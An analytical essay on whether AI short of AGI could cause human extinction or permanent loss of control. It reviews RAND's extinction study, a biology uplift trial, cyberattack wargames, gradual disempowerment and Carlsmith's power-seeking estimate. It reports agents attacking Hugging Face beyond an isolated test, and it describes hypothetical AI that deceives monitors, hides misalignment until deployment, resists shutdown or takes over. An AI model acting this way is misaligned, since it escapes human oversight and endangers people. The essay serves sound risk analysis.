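In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. As Michael Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they took three dangers that people commonly regard as existential (nuclear war, pathogens and climate change) and worked out how AI might use each of them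 to kill everyone. They considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They didn't count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society as success, so their findings are of little help in judging the risk of unrecoverable collapse.

The RAND team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, but they couldn't rule out extinction by pathogens. In the climate scenario they found "a true extinction threat", because some greenhouse gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic made each year, could make the whole planet too hot to live on. Yet the team also wrote that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental" here (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025). So the scenario that came closest to disproving their hypothesis may not need AI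 at all. It adds to the risk from AI only to the extent that AI makes such a plan more likely to succeed, perhaps by helping to hide the factories making the gases from international monitors.

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that none of their extinction scenarios could happen by accident. An AI bent on extinction would need four things:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
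- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection;
- the ability to keep operating with no people to maintain it.

The requirement to operate without people matters most for the no-AGI term. An AI that outlived humanity would need electricity, spare parts and repairs, which seems to require capable robots and skills about as broad as those of AGI. RAND's imaginary exterminator therefore belongs mostly in futures where AGI has arrived. In futures without AGI, people could supply the objective and do the physical work, but they couldn't kill everyone, since they would still be alive themselves. Extinction would probably require a weapon that keeps killing after its makers are dead. Long-lived greenhouse gases might do that, which is presumably why The Sociable's list of minimum capabilities for the climate scenario doesn't include operating without people.

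*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND, argued that an AI wouldn't need to kill everyone to take control, because conquerors seldom do. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI that seized power in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

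This is a good objection to generalizing about AI from RAND's work, but it is weaker for AI short of AGI. Conquering a population and holding on to power takes considerable strategic skill, and a system with that much skill may well be AGI. People could use weaker AI to conquer others, but people would still be in charge. The Observatory also complained that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to three methods. A weaker system is less likely to invent a fourth, although its users might choose one that RAND did not treat as a separate scenario, such as a cyberattack.

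### Engineered pandemics

For this route, AI doesn't have to plan or act on its own. It could be a system that can only answer questions about laboratory work, provided its answers get someone past an obstacle that would otherwise have stopped them. People would still have to decide to cause mass death, obtain the materials, do the laboratory work and release the result. RAND's team thought that an AI working without human help would need generally capable robots. The Existential Risk Observatory answered that the AI might instead hire people or persuade them to help.

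Researchers call the extra ability that AI gives a user "uplift". Measuring it requires comparing AI users with similar people who use ordinary sources. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison in a working laboratory. Between June and August 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned about half to use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

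Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference was not statistically significant either. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step, which might matter to someone who had more than eight weeks.

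Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues ran a further, unplanned analysis that pooled results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could plausibly do anything from reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The main result is only weak evidence that AI made no difference. The researchers planned the trial assuming completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the much lower rates they saw without AI, a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the odds of success almost two times in three. But the trial is evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn novices into competent virologists in a summer. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups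 named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Newer models may help more. *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This does not contradict the trial, which used older models and tested novices. A well-resourced group presumably knows which questions to ask and can check a model's answers, while Hong and colleagues suggest that their novices may have lacked the knowledge to do either.

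Neither finding shows how much a 2026 model would help a novice in a laboratory, or that anyone, with or without AI, could make a pathogen capable of ending humanity. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and its participants never had to combine their separate tasks into one complete project. Anthropic's judgement is about what a model can contribute to an attack, not whether the attack would work or how the world would respond.

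The later steps are harder still. Vermeer calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, even if it infected everyone. He thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species, though survivors scattered across several continents might never find one another. To leave only 4,000 people out of 8 billion, a pathogen that reached everyone would have to kill 99.99995% of them. RAND's team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality, and that AI could help to spread them quickly around the world. But they couldn't resolve how the attack would reach communities that cut themselves off as soon as they understood what was happening.

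They considered that an AI might use drones to spray pathogens on populations, but expected the infrastructure that AI now relies on to fail once enough people had died. They also noted that an attacker could combine methods. If nuclear weapons struck the surviving population centres, the pathogen might not need to stay more than 99% lethal. Extinction would be more likely if both attacks succeeded, but the attacker would have to control nuclear weapons as well as pathogens.

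### Nuclear warning and decision-making

The AI in a nuclear catastrophe could be very simple. A program with no goals, language or understanding of war could be dangerous because people rely on it to classify sensor readings, and it could mistake something harmless for incoming missiles.

RAND's team examined three ways in which AI might lead to nuclear use, each requiring different AI capabilities. A government might deliberately put AI into its nuclear decision-making, where even a crude system could contribute to a fatal mistake. Someone might use AI to deceive leaders with false messages about an adversary's intentions or with manipulated technical data. AI can already write convincing messages, but corrupting warning data also requires access to the systems that produce it. Finally, an AI might gain unauthorised control of nuclear systems, which would require serious hacking ability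 and weak safeguards.

In the first two cases, people still make the important choices. Officials have to adopt the system, leaders have to believe the warning and order a launch, and others have to carry out the order. The country under attack then decides whether to retaliate. Any of them might refuse or ask for more evidence, but automation can leave them less time to do so. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a war could grow out of automated systems, human decisions and incomplete information interacting, without an AI deciding to start it. A government that removed human checks to react faster would itself be removing some of these chances to prevent a war.

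This route probably needs the least AI of the three and would remain possible after AGI arrived, but it has the weakest connection with extinction. Vermeer argues that even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave some people alive. Weapons detonated over the areas with the most to burn would still produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

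RAND's reassurance therefore depends on people surviving a nuclear war, since AI might well help to start one. The Existential Risk Observatory stresses this point, saying that RAND's report treats both deception and unauthorised control as serious risks, and that the only reason it does not class them as existential is that a single nuclear winter is unlikely to kill everyone.

RAND's test was extinction, so its analysis leaves open whether survivors could rebuild. It did warn that a much smaller population with no functioning society would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, which could mean "a high risk of extinction even with a viable surviving human population". This path from nuclear war to extinction seems more credible than the war killing everyone directly, though it requires a second catastrophe before humanity recovers. Estimates with a deadline can easily miss it.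 If an AI error started a war in 2040 and the last survivors died in a volcanic winter in 2300, that outcome would not count as extinction in a forecast that ended in 2100.

### Cyberattacks and failing infrastructure

Infrastructure can break down without an attacker. If power companies, banks and hospitals all depend on the same AI component, one flaw could disable them all at once. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish this from a cascade, in which one service brings down another. For example, a power cut stops communications, and repair crews who can't communicate take longer to restore the power. The shared component could be a narrow program that does one routine job in many places. People create this danger through ordinary decisions about what to buy and automate, and they can reduce it by keeping independent backups.

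A deliberate attack needs AI that is good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and it needs people to choose the targets unless the AI acts on its own. Human hackers are already skilled enough for a local attack. In 2015, Russian military hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine for several hours. AI could make such attacks faster and more numerous.

AI systems have also attacked real organisations without permission. METR, a research group that evaluates AI, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during what was supposed to be an isolated test. People don't agree that these agents were AGI, so AI can cause unauthorised real-world harm before that question is settled, but the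 harm was nowhere near existential. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, concealment and resisting shutdown.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American security officials facing a far larger cyberattack. About a week into the crisis, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's computer systems. Many players thought that existing capabilities would be inadequate, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. They wanted secure communications, backup systems for critical infrastructure and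 a plan prepared in advance. Because the researchers wrote the scenario, the exercise isn't evidence of how likely such an attack is, but it does suggest which barriers might fail if one happened.

Turning off the AI might not be enough. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that copies may be running in several countries and that essential services may depend on it. But even a long, widespread failure would be far from extinction. Some communities depend much less than others on electricity grids and global supply chains. An attack on software also leaves most engineers alive and many machines repairable, at least at first. For the collapse to be permanent, something would have to keep defeating every attempt at repair, or destroy the knowledge and people needed for repairs. Models of interdependent networks can show how failures spread between them, but Sienicki and Sienicki caution that these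 results do not establish a path to extinction or permanent collapse.

A cyberattack may be more dangerous for the response it provokes than for the damage it does directly. In the RAND exercises, players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A real government that blamed the wrong country might retaliate against it, and a cyberattack that could not have ended civilisation by itself could then lead to nuclear war. That war would be an existential catastrophe only if humanity died out or never recovered.

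### Does such a small risk matter?

A sceptic could accept nearly all of this and still object that these routes worsen existing dangers but rarely make them existential. RAND's findings support that view, especially for nuclear weapons, as does the lack of any detailed account of how an infrastructure failure would become permanent. On this view, AI-assisted pandemics and cyberattacks deserve attention for the harm they could do to living people, but should add little to an estimate of existential risk.

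The sceptic can also say that only part of the remaining risk comes from AI, since pandemics and nuclear war would threaten people without it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an existential pandemic this century would be 1.0% without AI and is 1.3% with it. AI then adds 0.3 percentage points. By the end of the century, perhaps every serious bioweapons programme will use AI for something, so AI might be *involved* in nearly all of the 1.3%. Counting all of that risk as AI risk would more than quadruple AI's apparent contribution.

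Multiplying Ord's one-in-thirty estimate for engineered pandemics by the 1.4 from Hong and colleagues' trial would not give AI's contribution to the risk. The 1.4 describes novices' success at separate laboratory tasks, while Ord's estimate covers existential catastrophes from any engineered pandemic, including those that experts or governments might cause. His estimate may also already allow for better technology.

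These are good reasons to make the no-AGI term small, but not zero. RAND's team couldn't rule out extinction by pathogens, and nobody has shown that civilisation would always recover from a nuclear war. The law of total probability includes every route, however unlikely, so leaving these possibilities out of an estimate sets their probability to zero without an argument.

Even a very small existential risk from AI without AGI can make up most of the total risk estimated by someone who doubts that AGI will arrive. If the invented figures from earlier, a 5% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe and a 2% chance that it becomes existential, apply to futures without AGI, the risk in those futures is 0.1%. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving, and a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, then estimates a 0.05% risk from AGI and a 0.095% risk from AI without AGI.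 Nearly two-thirds of this person's total comes from futures in which AGI never arrives.

The 2% risk without AGI in the first set of illustrative figures would need far more justification. If sudden catastrophes were the only source of that risk, it would require something like a 10% chance of a civilisation-scale AI disaster and a 20% chance that humanity never recovered from it. Neither RAND nor Sienicki and Sienicki argue that humanity would fail to survive or recover that often.

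## Could humanity lose control of its future gradually without AGI?

AI might weaken institutions until they can't survive a shock, or take over so much work that governments and companies no longer need people. It might also help a small group seize power and never give it up. Systems well short of AGI could start any of these processes, but it is less clear that they could complete one, because people who still do much of the world's work would keep some power to resist. The best-known account of gradual loss assumes that AI can do nearly all of that work.

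### Many small harms and one last shock

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes the catastrophe, typically through the actions of a single misaligned superintelligence. The effects spread quickly through connected infrastructure, and each resource the superintelligence gains helps it gain more. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that interact over years and weaken society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

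She illustrates the second hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, mass surveillance is routine, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Unstable financial markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust what they read or hear, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The attack is much like those in the previous section, but it does more damage because the society it hits is already weakened.

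In Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, the accumulated harms lower Q, the probability that humanity avoids every existential outcome after a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of such a catastrophe is 5% and that AI's damage to institutions lowers Q from 98% to 90%. The existential risk from this route rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, even though the catastrophe is no more likely. The catastrophe itself could be unrelated to AI, such as a volcanic eruption.

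*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses Ord's term "existential risk factor" for influences of this kind, which make an existential catastrophe more likely, or weaken the response to one, without necessarily being catastrophes themselves. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might push them to develop or use worse weapons. The paper traces several such influences to AI that already exists or that developers are clearly on course to build. Recommendation algorithms can spread falsehoods and polarise voters, which makes it harder to pass laws against serious dangers or to get the public to cooperate in a pandemic. Rivalry over AI can divert money and attention from other threats and raise the chance of nuclear war.

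Most of these routes don't involve AGI. The exception is an AI arms race, which could get developers into a habit of cutting corners on safety that they might keep when they build AGI. That harm would come after AGI arrives, so it belongs with the conditional risk.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't estimate how likely any of this is, and they largely set aside how AI could reduce existential risk. AI's net effect on that risk depends both on algorithms that spread rumours about vaccines and on models that help to design vaccines. Their map of causes gives good reason to think that AI poses some existential risk even without AGI, but it can't show that present AI makes humanity less safe on balance.

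The weakest part of the accumulative hypothesis is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. That is a reason to expect a collapse to spread, but little reason to expect that survivors could never rebuild, and the world economy did recover from COVID-19.

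Her story doesn't seem to assume AGI, or at least doesn't need to. It comes closest in its account of the economy, where new jobs never appear in large numbers because AI systems handle their own maintenance, optimisation and even creative development. With weaker AI, there would be less unemployment in 2040, but the surveillance, the deepfakes and the cyberattack could all remain.

### Institutions that no longer need people

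*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of control that requires no collapse. People could lose their influence over the economy and public services even as the economy grew quickly and the services improved.

They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests, though imperfectly, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also can't run without human labour and thought, so they have had to keep people alive, reasonably capable and reasonably cooperative. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far.

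In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. People earn money by working, and their spending influences what companies produce. If AI does the work better or more cheaply, people lose the wages they would have spent. Companies also hand over decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers to AI, because those that wait for human approval lose business to those that don't. People might still live comfortably on dividends or state benefits while a growing share of the economy served AI operations. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer compete with AI for land and energy, and they struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is rich.

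States depend on people for taxes, administration and defence. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, so they have less need to win their cooperation and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Taxes on AI profits might have a similar effect. Governments also have to worry that police and soldiers, who come from the population they control, will refuse orders. Automated forces would remove that worry. And if AI drafted and interpreted the law, citizens might need AI's help to understand it.

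The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always depended on people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that create, select and pass on ideas could keep such an ideology going. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies, though the harm so far has been slight.

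These social systems might not correct one another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, this would solve the problem of income but make citizens depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could also spend some of their growing profits on lobbying against restrictions. None of this requires an AI system to seek power or disobey its owner, so making each AI system follow its instructions would not be enough to stop the process.

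*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces this to a shorter chain, in which capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. A generous basic income would break that chain but not the longer one, because people would still not have much influence.

### How much work would AI have to replace?

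Kulveit and colleagues write that people could lose their influence "even without any single transformative advance in AI capabilities". This means only that no one advance has to be large, not that AGI is unnecessary. They attribute the loss mainly to machines that can compete with people in "almost all societal functions", including work, decision-making, art and companionship. That range is very close to the definition of AGI in Open Philanthropy's contest, which covered nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks.

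So the full version of gradual disempowerment assumes AGI under another name. Developers could reach AGI in small steps, and humanity could then lose control in small steps, but the risk would still depend on AGI.

In a 2024 essay that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Andrew Critch estimated a 50% chance, on top of other dangers, that people will slowly hand the planet over to AGI once it exists and die out as a result. He placed four-fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040. His figure is far above most of the estimates in the previous sections, but it concerns what happens after AGI arrives, so we can't use it for the no-AGI term.

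Whether some of this risk requires AGI can still depend on how AGI is defined. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, AI that falls short in a few office jobs isn't AGI, yet it could replace most human work. In a simplified economic model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages rise as automation begins and then collapse before AI can do every task. People might therefore lose most of their economic influence without AGI in the strictest sense. The systems responsible would count as AGI under several looser definitions, so whether this happens without AGI is mostly a matter of labels.

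The argument is much weaker if AI progress stops short of AGI. If AI took over half of today's tasks and then stalled, workers would gain economic weight, since wages rise in the early part of that same model. Governments would still need taxpayers and recruits, and a strike could still shut down a port or a hospital. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even the worst institutions of the past relied on people, which left people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet their basic needs. Half-automated institutions would still rely on people in this way.

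Some parts of the argument need less than others, as the following comparison shows.

| Gradual route | What AI has to do | Does it need AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated harms (Kasirzadeh) | Deceive and monitor people, attack software, displace some workers | No, but something must also make the collapse permanent |
| AI as a risk factor (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen) | Worsen politics, public information or relations between states | No, except where an arms race leads to unsafe AGI |
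| An economy that can do without people | Nearly all work, including decisions | Yes, under most definitions |
| A state that can do without ordinary taxpayers | Produce most of the government's revenue | Perhaps not, since oil has done something similar |
| A state that can do without human police and soldiers | Surveillance, command, and physical enforcement by machines | Not to reduce their number, but probably to replace them all |
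| A culture that can do without people | Create, select and pass on ideas unaided | Probably, though weaker AI can already influence culture |

### A small group that takes power

The dependence on soldiers and officials also limits anyone who wants to seize power, because a plot normally needs many people to cooperate and any of them might refuse or talk. A leader whose AI systems did the work of officers and civil servants would need fewer willing people. Someone at the company that built those systems might secretly train them to be loyal to him, and testers might miss this loyalty, which would become apparent only after an army had adopted the systems. Or an agency could keep the most capable model to itself and use its planning and hacking abilities against opponents who had nothing comparable.

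In all these cases, the AI can lack goals of its own. Carlsmith's APS systems make plans and understand what power would achieve, but people using a less independent system could do both themselves. The people behind Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, chose the target and planned the operation themselves. An ambitious security service with a far more capable tool could do far more harm, even if the tool were no more of an agent than Stuxnet.

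We could object that the people and the software together have all of Carlsmith's properties, so the argument only changes where the agency is. But that change matters in practice, because police can arrest conspirators, a company can cut off their access, and a small group has limited time to direct its systems. Each of these checks would be weaker against AI that pursued its own goals.

But AI without agency can still be AGI. Because Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately, a tool could count as Competent AGI on their scale even if it acted only when asked. The case for harm without agency shows that Carlsmith's threshold can leave out serious dangers, but not that narrow AI is enough to cause them.

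Seizing a country doesn't require AGI, since people have done it without any AI. For this to become an existential catastrophe, the new rulers would also have to keep power permanently and deprive humanity as a whole of its future. Dictators die, their security services split, and rival countries outgrow or defeat them. A ruler with a fully automated army and economy might avoid most of these problems, but that much automation would require AGI. It would also be risky for the ruler, who would have dismissed most of the people able to intervene if the AI stopped obeying.

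Surveillance seems to merit more attention in futures without AGI, because a regime that can stop its workers from organising doesn't need to replace them. The technology is already common. By the time Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen wrote, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, Ring, had partnerships with more than 2,000 American police departments. They argue that the "emergence and stabilisation" of an Orwellian autocracy would be an existential catastrophe, whatever its probability. The spread of cameras makes it more plausible that such a regime would emerge, but is little evidence of whether it would last.

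To last indefinitely, a regime has to keep becoming harder to overthrow. If its people have a 3% chance of bringing it down each year, it has about a 5% chance of lasting a century and a 0.2% chance of lasting two. If that annual chance instead halves every decade, because surveillance improves faster than people's ways around it, the regime has about a 55% chance of never falling. These numbers are invented, but they show why a very stable dictatorship wouldn't be enough for humanity to lose control permanently. Nobody has shown that surveillance by narrow AI would keep lowering the chance of overthrow in this way, or that it would do so across the whole world.

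### Could people notice and turn back?

A gradual loss of control gives people time to respond. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century, so a fall to 20%, for example, would be easy to notice. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track figures like this, along with the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, but they doubt that noticing would be enough. Kasirzadeh compares accumulating AI risk with climate change, a gradual danger that people noticed long ago but have not stopped.

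Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why people might fail to reverse the process. Countries and companies that hold back may lose ground to those that don't, so people could end up with the least influence in the strongest economies. Apparent prosperity can hide this loss of influence. Most importantly, strikes, tax revolts and mass protests work because employers and governments need people, so these tactics would stop working as that need disappeared.

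This last reason applies only once AI has replaced a great deal of human work. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people can still intervene now, for example by requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenues. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, and they say no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. But their argument that the loss of control would be permanent concerns the later stages of the process, and people may have many years before then in which reversal is difficult but possible.

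Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that people are unlikely to do nothing during those years. He criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for describing societies that slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, they include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that might slow it down. He points to English textile workers who smashed machinery in 1811–1812, and to recent strikes over AI in the creative industries. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation.

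Jedlička expects conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost out because of it. This conflict could begin early, because people act on what they believe a technology will do to them. He uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval caused by the expectation of a technological breakthrough. The upheaval can happen even if the breakthrough doesn't, so a society could fall into serious conflict over AGI that it never builds.

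Part of this criticism is too strong. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens do resist surveillance, but governments respond with more of it. She also says that a society's capacity to correct itself diminishes as harms accumulate, which implies that it has some to begin with. Kulveit and colleagues expect unrest too, and think automated security forces could predict and suppress it. The disagreement is about whether resistance would work, and Jedlička's historical examples don't help him much on that question. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Conflict might even speed up automation, since a government that feared a revolt would have a reason to replace police officers with machines.

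Jedlička is more persuasive when he objects to the idea of a uniform worldwide process. The European Union has strong labour protections and may absorb job losses better than the United States, while the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI. For disempowerment to be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, the process must either reach completion in nearly every country or do so in countries that come to dominate the rest.

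They expect competition to cause this, which assumes that keeping people in charge is expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expect supervised AI to outcompete unsupervised AI commercially. Each side may be right about a different stage of AI. While systems still make costly mistakes that people can catch, a company that supervises them probably has an advantage. Once AI is better than its supervisors at nearly everything, checking its work mostly adds delay, and the pressure to stop checking becomes much stronger. AI that capable would be AGI under most definitions.

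## What does a chain of required steps imply about the risk?

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. Carlsmith studies a different danger, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. He lists six premises, estimates the probability of each assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies them to get about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. The multiplication is correct, but the result covers only one kind of AI catastrophe. Reviewers of his report also gave totals that differ by a factor of nearly four million. A later essay by Alex Bates argued that uncertainty about the steps makes a low risk more likely than most people suppose. Whether his argument should lower anyone's estimate depends on which kind of average they use.

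### The six premises

The premises are about APS systems, meaning AI with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Each entry in the last column is the product of the probabilities from the first row through that row.

| Premise (by 2070) | Assumes | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | Nothing | 65% | 65% |
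| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 1 | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 1–2 | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 1–3 | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 1–4 | 40% | 5.4% |
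| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 1–5 | 95% | 5.1% |

The first premise gives the probability of arrival, although it requires only that people *could* build APS systems. Carlsmith assigns it 65% but doesn't argue for that number in the report, and he invites readers to substitute their own forecasts. The probabilities of the other five premises multiply to 7.9%, which is his estimate of the risk if the first premise holds. This is the figure to compare with the 15% in Beckstead's contest, though only loosely, because the 15% was for AGI and had no deadline for the catastrophe.

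On the second premise, he expects planning and strategic awareness to be useful for many tasks, or to emerge anyway as AI becomes more sophisticated. He gives a 20% chance that the premise is false, mostly to account for futures in which collections of specialised systems do these tasks without together qualifying as an APS system.

The third premise concerns how hard it is to build a safe system compared with a dangerous one that still looks attractive to deploy. Carlsmith thinks it would be very hard to build a system that would not seek unintended power under any circumstances. But developers may need only a system that behaves well in the circumstances it meets, and they can limit its abilities and monitor it. He is also unsure how often a dangerous system would look attractive to deploy. It might pretend to be safe, but only if it cared about being deployed and could fool people who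 were looking for deception. Developers might also deploy it because they were overconfident or because a competitor was about to deploy something similar.

His probability rises back to 65% for the fourth premise, that misaligned AI will do a trillion dollars of damage. If the second and third premises hold, dangerous systems are already tempting to deploy. A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and he expects smaller failures to give some warning first. He doubts that everyone would heed it, since developers would differ widely in caution and countries have cooperated poorly on climate change. The 65% assumes that the first three premises are true. Multiplying the four probabilities gives a 13.5% chance of that much damage by this route.

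After damage on that scale, companies might still recall products and governments might ban some systems. Carlsmith points out that countries cut back nuclear power after accidents and that humanity has so far held back from cloning people. These corrections could fail if capabilities rose too quickly for anyone to learn from mistakes, or if safe systems cost so much more that careful developers fell behind. A misaligned system might also behave well for years after deployment while it waited for a better opportunity. Carlsmith gives the fifth premise a 40% probability.

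The sixth would be false if the AI systems that took over created a good future. Some people expect this because they think sufficiently intelligent minds would converge on the right values. Carlsmith doubts it, and notes that an AI designed to lose at chess wouldn't start trying to win just because it became more intelligent. He accepts that humanity might one day choose to share power with AI, but he worries that people could lose power without choosing to.

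### How firm is the 5%?

Carlsmith tried low-end and high-end probabilities for the premises and got totals of about 1% and about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Multiplying many probabilities magnifies any optimism or pessimism that affects all of them. Making each of the first five premises a fifth more likely would have raised his total to 12.8%, and making each a fifth less likely would have lowered it to 1.7%.

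In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%, without stating which premises he had changed. Expecting APS systems sooner can't explain the whole increase, because even if the first premise were certain, his original estimates for the other five would give only 7.9%. He must also have become more worried about at least one later step, or about catastrophes that don't fit the chain.

An appendix to his report compresses the argument into three premises:

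- APS systems become possible and affordable (65%).
- Building safe ones is much harder than building dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy (35%).
- Dangerous systems disempower people on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe (20%).

The product is 4.55%, which he again rounds to 5%. The middle figure is lower than the 40% in the longer version because it no longer assumes strong incentives to build APS systems. The longer version gives 80% × 40% = 32% for strong incentives and difficult alignment together, so the extra three points must come from the futures without strong incentives. The last figure is also a little lower than in the longer version, where the final three premises multiply to 24.7%. The close agreement between the totals is only weak evidence that the number of steps didn't bias him, since he admits that he was already used to thinking in terms of six.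 (Yudkowsky's "multiple-stage fallacy" is the name for the bias he was trying to avoid.)

Other people's answers vary far more. Twelve reviewers gave overall estimates, and most also gave probabilities for the separate premises. The ranges below exclude Nate Soares's answers after the first premise because he merged the later premises.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Lowest reviewer | Highest reviewer |
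|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 10% | Over 99% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 0.1% | 80% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10% | 95% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | Far below 1% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | Below 0.1%, perhaps through a misreading | 98% |

The lowest total, from the philosopher David Thorstad, was 0.00002%. The highest, from Soares, was over 77%. In Soares's opposing model, survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. Thorstad gave the third premise 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%. Replacing those two answers with Carlsmith's 40% would raise Thorstad's total to about 0.7%, or 32,000 times as much. Most of the disagreement between Thorstad and Carlsmith is about whether safe AI would be much harder to build and whether people could contain the dangerous kind.

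Seven of the twelve reviewers gave a total below 5%. The median of all twelve estimates is just under 3%, but the arithmetic mean is about 17% because a few very high estimates raise it.

### When a premise is false

Carlsmith's 5% covers only catastrophes that centre on misaligned power-seeking. The other 95% includes catastrophes that AI could cause in other ways, such as through people misusing it or a misaligned system doing fatal harm without seeking power. The forecaster Eli Lifland, another of the reviewers, put the risk from Carlsmith's scenario at 30% but the risk of any existential catastrophe caused by AI at 35–40%.

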